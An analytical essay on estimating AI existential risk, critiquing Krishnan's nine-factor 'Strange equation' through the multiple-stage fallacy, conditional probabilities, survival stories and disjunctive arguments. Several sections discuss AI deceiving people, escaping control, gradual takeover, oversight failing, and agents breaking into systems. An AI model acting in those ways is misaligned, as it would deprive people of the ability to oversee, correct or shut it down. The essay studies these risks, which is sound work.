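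Not everyone accepts that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's most scornful example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that Yudkowsky had described a way to get predictions wrong, but said his own probabilities were already conditional. He wanted to see how well the method worked in more cases before anyone called it a fallacy. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament team, used the method all the time.

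Another commenter explained why conditional probabilities might not have been enough to save Kaufman's estimate. By Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be more likely to develop a way of reviving people. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact but hard to follow. Kaufman would have had to think of that explanation and others like it, then revise about 30 probabilities to match.

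### Krishnan's reply

Krishnan knew about the fallacy but said he was not very worried about it, because he expected people to set each factor with the others in mind. That answer is valid if they do, but it conflicts with his assumption that the factors are independent.

The adjustment is hard to make. To estimate the last factor, a person has to imagine a world with an intelligent, uncontrollable, deceptive AI that improves itself and has no rivals, and then judge how fast that AI would have developed.

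Adjusting only partly for the connections between the conditions still leaves the total too low. In the example of easy and hard worlds, the correct factors after the first are between 82% and 90%. Suppose someone raises those eight factors from 50% to 70%, which probably feels like a big concession. The total is then 2.9%, about a seventh of the correct 19%.

The same problem affects Krishnan's suggestion of a separate Metaculus question for each condition. Forecasters would give nine unconditional probabilities, and multiplying them would again assume that the conditions are independent. The questions would have to be conditional, such as whether AI will be deceptive *if* it has already met the previous seven conditions. Nobody could score forecasts on that question unless all seven came true.

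Krishnan was more worried about the opposite mistake, merging the factors. Merging them all means going back to guessing the probability of a single event. Merging some stretches a word like "intelligence" to cover acting in the world, escaping control and self-improvement as well, until it no longer has a definite meaning. Carlsmith similarly argues that an argument with very few premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on. This is a good reason to keep the nine factors separate.

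### Later disputes over the same method

The size of the adjustment can matter a great deal, as a more recent argument shows. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and estimated the risk by listing five ways humanity might escape.

| Way of escape | Chance that it works, if those above have failed | Risk remaining |
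|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better safety methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| People notice the danger and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bulldog considered a 2.6% risk appallingly high. He also anticipated the objection and answered that, unlike Silver, he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages".

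Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so doesn't make an estimate safe. He objected in particular to Bulldog's "outside view" of each step, a general sense that any controversial step is uncertain. Harms showed that the same habit can just as easily produce an alarming number. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about any particular year gives each a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival. The chance of disaster within the century is then 63%.

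The objection is strongest against the two 70% figures in Bulldog's list. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that suggests the problem is hard, which makes better methods more likely to fail too. Bulldog thought a solution would still be reasonably likely. Doubling the chance that better methods fail, from 30% to 60%, would alone double the total to 5.2%. Bulldog and Harms agree about the arithmetic but disagree about how much one failure would reveal about the chance of the next.

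Pessimists can make the same mistake. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct an AI and the time when it is too powerful to correct, and that nobody can get all of them right on the first try. Simplicia asks whether he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy himself by splitting survival into stages. If 24 independent changes each have a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is only 29%. For a 90% chance of survival, each would need a 99.6% chance of going well.

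Simplicia compares this to image generators. They work, although a sceptic could once have listed hands, birds, composition and colour as separate obstacles and multiplied the probabilities of overcoming each one to conclude that failure was nearly certain. That calculation would have been wrong because the obstacles weren't independent. The comparison is imperfect, because developers improved image generators by trial and error and bad pictures harmed nobody.

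A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that dependence does not always favour the optimist. Which way the correction goes depends on the team's record. A team that has prevented every problem so far deserves more confidence, but one that keeps noticing problems only after they occur will probably miss the next one too.

### Distributions in place of single numbers

Bates tried another repair, replacing each single probability with a spread of possible values because most people are very unsure about each factor. The technique came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Drake equation. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

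A small example shows why the low values dominate. If two factors vary independently and each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but three of the four are far below it, because a single low factor is enough to make the product low. The imbalance grows with more factors. Bates cautioned that the result holds only if catastrophe requires every step in the chain.

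The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The calculation turns each of the *n* possible risks into odds, takes the *n*th root of their product and converts the result back into a probability. A commenter objected that this is the wrong average for deciding what to bet. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the chance of winning a bet is 1% or 49%. The overall chance is the ordinary average, 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down. The ordinary average of Bates's results was 9.65%, six times the 1.6% figure.

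Bates replied that either average was defensible and that the spread mattered more than any summary of it. The geometric mean is often used to pool several people's forecasts, and Bates's data did begin as a survey. But the commenter seems to be right about the probability of a catastrophe when we don't know which sort of world we are in. To calculate it, we weight the risk in each sort of world by the chance of being in it and add up the results, which gives the ordinary average.

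When uncertain factors vary independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Replacing Krishnan's estimates with independent distributions that have the same averages would therefore leave his average total unchanged. In the example above, the average is 25%, which is 50% times 50%. If the two factors were instead always high together or low together, the product would be 81% half the time and 1% the other half, and the average would rise to 41%.

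## Must all nine conditions hold for a catastrophe?

A catastrophe probably doesn't require all nine of Krishnan's conditions. At least four of them seem to make a catastrophe more likely without being necessary for one. A commenter on Manifold Markets objected that some conditions were unnecessary but didn't say which ones.

The objection matters because the equation counts only the futures in which every condition holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eight conditions other than uniqueness all hold in 10% of futures, and that uniqueness also holds in 30% of those. The equation then gives a risk of 3% and leaves out the 7% of futures in which several AI systems meet the other eight conditions. If catastrophe follows in all of the 3% and half of the 7%, the true risk is 6.5%, more than double the equation's answer.

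A condition is necessary only if people would be safe without it, even when the other eight hold. Krishnan makes roughly this claim about his conditions in Strange Loop Canon, but he hedges. For example, he says people "could still be okay" if the AI develops slowly. To justify a factor in the product, he would have to show that they *would* be okay.

### Uniqueness

Krishnan defends this condition by arguing that rivals hold one another in check. He also remarks that viruses and asteroids are not unique. That seems to weaken his argument, since one virus can cause a pandemic while many others exist.

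*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a threat that comes from the number of AI systems. In its scenario, millions of AIs, each about as intelligent as a person, control weapons systems and large parts of the economy. Strategic competition between these AIs and humans could destroy humanity, even though none of the AIs is unique or superintelligent.

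Krishnan has conceded a milder version of this. In Freethink's *4 dangers of artificial intelligence* (2023), he wrote that widespread AI could cause "algorithmic flash crashes", like the stock market crash in which trading programs reacted to one another in unforeseen ways. Regulators responded to that crash with circuit breakers and closer supervision. He expected people to handle AI the same way, but that only works if people can recover from the first crash.

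Rivalry between AI systems offers some protection. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that if many AI systems have similar power and coordinate little, perhaps none could take over, because the others might stop it. He thinks this may resemble the reason no human has yet destroyed humanity. However, rivalry between humans has protected other species much less than it has protected humans. AI systems could likewise keep one another from ruling the world and still leave people with little say in it. Uniqueness therefore affects how likely a catastrophe is, but isn't necessary for one.

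### Fast development

Krishnan thought people could test and correct an AI that developed slowly. Slow development gives them time, but they still have to notice the problem and agree to act on it.

Companies might hand decisions to AI one at a time, first in purchasing, then in hiring and lending, because each change saves money. No single step would look like a loss of control, but after thirty years people might no longer understand these systems well enough to take the decisions back. This scenario shows only that a slow loss of control is possible, and how likely it is remains very uncertain.

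Competition would make it hard to stop AI development partway. Cappelen and colleagues describe it as a race that no participant can end alone, because a ban would need worldwide agreement and every participant wants the benefits of advanced AI.

Whether the slow route ends in an *existential* catastrophe depends partly on the definition. Cappelen and colleagues would count a world in which AI is so dominant that people can't make meaningful choices, but not one in which AI holds political power while leaving people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Both would count under the broader definition, which requires only that humanity permanently lose control over its future.

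### Deception

Krishnan expected people to switch off any dangerous AI that couldn't deceive them. He was just as confident in 2023, when he wrote that people had "plenty of nukes at the ready" if AI systems began to seem deceptive or malicious.

People can see a danger and still fail to remove it. An AI that runs hospitals, payments and power grids might be openly untrustworthy, yet turning it off might cause too much disruption. If copies of it ran in many countries, all their governments would have to cooperate to shut it down.

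In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares (2021) disagreed with Carlsmith about how people respond to visible danger. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a 10-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks. He predicted that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defended that research, whereas AI has much richer defenders.

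Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought a vivid enough disaster would change people's behaviour. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and nations threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough. He doubted it would happen, because the AI would have to be able to do that much damage but unable to kill everyone.

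OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its tests found high levels of deception, which gives Krishnan some support. But nobody outside the company depended on that model yet, and switching off a system that hospitals and banks already rely on would be much harder.

### Which conditions survive the test

A catastrophe doesn't strictly require uniqueness, fast development or deception. It probably doesn't require self-improvement either, because the millions of human-level systems that Cappelen and colleagues describe wouldn't need it, and human engineers could make AI more capable themselves.

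The case for requiring the other five conditions is stronger, as long as the threat is an AI acting against people's wishes. Such an AI has to be intelligent, act effectively, pursue goals of its own, escape control and want something people would not accept. The case is weaker for misuse, because a terrorist group could do enormous harm with an AI that obeyed it perfectly and had no goals of its own. Krishnan could reasonably answer that his equation isn't about misuse, but then it covers only part of the risk from AI.

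If each condition has a 70% probability, removing four of the nine raises the product from 4% to 17%. The 17% is a ceiling on the risk, because a catastrophe might not follow even when all five remaining conditions hold. Uniqueness, speed, deception and self-improvement still matter then, because they affect whether a capable and hostile AI would succeed.

Krishnan could also defend all nine conditions as a description of one especially dangerous kind of AI, which would suit the name "Scary AI". But he compared his total with Carlsmith's, and Carlsmith's premises come much closer to being necessary for a catastrophe. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that basically any story of AI catastrophe includes enormous damage and humanity's loss of power. The exceptions he found most plausible were narrow, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

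### Disjunctive arguments

In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough for an outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that the total probability can't be lower than that of the most likely route. In a conjunctive argument, every condition must hold, so the total can't be higher than the probability of the least likely condition.

Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate was low in large part because Carlsmith had split catastrophe, rather than survival, into stages that must all occur. Someone who knows nothing about AI and guesses 50% for each of nine stages will get a risk of 0.2% if catastrophe requires all nine, but 99.8% if survival does.

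To illustrate the point, Soares listed three things humanity might need to survive until 2070. One of them concerns alignment, the task of giving AI goals that fit what people want.

| What survival might require | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% |
| An alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy | 75% |
| Researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it | 60% |
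| All three | 22.5% |

These weren't Soares's own estimates. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether humanity needs all three, which is far from certain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. This is the Manifold commenter's objection applied to a pessimist's argument. If humanity would survive half of the futures in which at least one of the three is missing, its overall chance of survival is 61%.

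Carlsmith didn't think either format was right in general. Some predictions need several separate things to happen, such as a prediction that lightning will hit you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought one should split a claim into as many parts as it really has and make any common cause a separate premise. Soares accepted that arguments differ in this way, but believed survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. This disagreement is about AI, so the choice of format can't settle it.

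Soares's estimate also changed with the number of stages. His rough figures gave a 77% risk with Carlsmith's three-premise argument and 69% with the six-premise version. He thought both were too low.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead. They list four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and give the main obstacle to each:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI. The obstacle is the speed of recent progress and the talent and money behind it.
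- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. The obstacle is the race to develop AI.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. The obstacle is that AI and people may compete for resources, and that people plan to control AI.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The obstacle is that ever more powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards.

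Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. The table shows five illustrative sets of estimates. Each percentage is the chance that one way works, given that those to its left have failed.

| Viewpoint | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
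| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's total risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, even though their chances of failure at each step differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, given the obstacles, and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To keep the total risk below 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful would still have to be more than 75% confident that either alignment or oversight will work if it does.

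Like Krishnan's, this calculation multiplies probabilities, but its factors are better justified. If the list of ways to survive is complete, a catastrophe means that all of them failed, so every factor is necessary. The factors are also explicitly conditional probabilities.

Dung has argued in print that the list may be incomplete because it gives little attention to futures in which many powerful AI systems escape human oversight but stop one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues mention such a stalemate and treat it as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that this label helps only if people consider such futures when they estimate the chance that oversight works. If a fifth way of surviving had a 50% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%.

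Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, because people may overlook ways to survive. Arguments that describe a route to destruction give a lower bound, because there may be other routes. He recommends using both methods, and notes that if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Krishnan's nine conditions describe only one route to catastrophe, so by this reasoning his total is closer to a lower bound on the risk than to an estimate of it. But Dung's bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are about right, because a bad guess at any one of them can make the total too high or too low.

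### Time and repeated chances

Krishnan says "probably" to an AI that is smart, self-improving, fast and possibly alien in its morality, which covers four of his nine conditions. His total was below 5%, which is hard to reconcile with that "probably" because the formula has no end date. If "probably" means 60%, the other five conditions must have less than about an 8% chance of all holding once those four do. This seems too low for the long run, because the five include agency and the ability to act in the world, which such an AI would probably have. Krishnan may have had a nearer date in mind when he chose his numbers.

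The formula also leaves out how many AI systems people will build. Drake's equation begins with the rate at which stars form and ends with a length of time, so it accounts for how many chances a detectable civilisation has to arise. Krishnan kept only the fractions in between. Suppose the probability that any one advanced system meets all the conditions is only 0.2%. If companies build 100 such systems and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one is dangerous is

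1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup> ≈ 18%

A hundred systems existing at the same time couldn't each be unique, so the calculation works only if they come one after another or if uniqueness isn't required.

The risks would not really be independent either, because developers share training methods and face similar laws. If either all 100 systems had the same fatal flaw or none did, the total risk would stay at 0.2%. Engineers might also learn from each system. If the risk fell by a twentieth with each new system, the total would be about 4%. But later systems will probably be more capable, which could raise the risk instead. A low risk from each system can therefore still add up to a high overall risk, depending mostly on how well people learn.

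### Krishnan's other arguments

Krishnan's optimism never depended only on the equation. In his original essay, he called it "a bad bet" to teach a system everything about the world while trying to control it with hard constraints. He preferred to engage with AI and bring it up like a child, who learns first to speak, then how the world works, and eventually when to be polite and not to hit people. He acknowledged that much of a child's development is "biological programming". This is the main weakness of the comparison, because an AI doesn't start with a child's instincts.

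Krishnan also doubted that anyone could make credible engineering claims about how to align an autonomous, intelligent AI. A reader found this odd because humans are autonomous and intelligent too, and suggested that engineers might be able to formalise whatever keeps humans in check.

In his 2023 Freethink article, Krishnan complained that people were confusing AI's existing faults with speculative ones. He sorted the problems into technical failures, misuse, social side effects and harmful autonomous action, and separated those that already existed from those that might appear later. He dismissed ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity, because such programs could not act coherently for long enough. That was true at the time, but AI agents now carry out long tasks and some have broken into real organisations' systems, so reassurance based on AI's current limits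 may not last long.

By 2025 he had made a more general argument, in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*. People have always adjusted to new technology, and they do so at human speed. AI can't instantly solve whatever problem it is given, and growth is limited by things such as energy, materials and the difficulty of coordinating people. He considers safety part of ordinary engineering, because nobody would drive a car that sometimes blew up or turned the wrong way.

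The point about limits is a good reason to doubt the most sudden disasters, but a weaker reason to doubt a slow loss of control, which could happen at human speed. The car comparison applies best to faults that users notice and dislike, and people may not notice deception.

Krishnan's historical evidence is weaker. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann warned that the world was dangerously small for the weapons people would have by 1980, and Krishnan notes that the catastrophe never came. But if the risk had been 0.5% every year, humanity would have had a 70% chance of surviving 70 years, so survival so far doesn't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming.

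Much of Krishnan's case is a forecast of how people will respond to AI, and one reader thought this set his equation apart from Drake's. One possible response is regulation, which Krishnan debated with Scott Alexander in late 2025. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that safety rules would have an effect on the race "too small to matter", and put their cost at 1–2% of the cost of training a model. Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that rules slow down a whole organisation. He estimated that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but thought the department strains the business far more than that percentage suggests.

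Alexander answered that his figure already allowed for delay and complexity. He expected regulation to be useless or slightly harmful in most futures but to prevent extinction in a few, which would justify the slight harm. Krishnan agreed that safety work could help "if done sensibly", but he doubted that the rules under discussion would lower P(doom) much. He also gave little weight to AI improving itself without human involvement or time for people to adjust. They disagreed mainly about whether particular rules would work, and the essays contain little evidence on that.

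In his reply to Alexander, Krishnan also used a different method. He listed five uncertain factors, including how fast AI develops, how hard alignment is and whether one company or several lead. He gave each factor four possible levels and had Claude assign probabilities to the resulting 1,024 possible worlds. He didn't claim the results were accurate, but this method can give a separate risk to each future in which AI has rivals or develops slowly, while the Strange equation treats all of those futures as safe.
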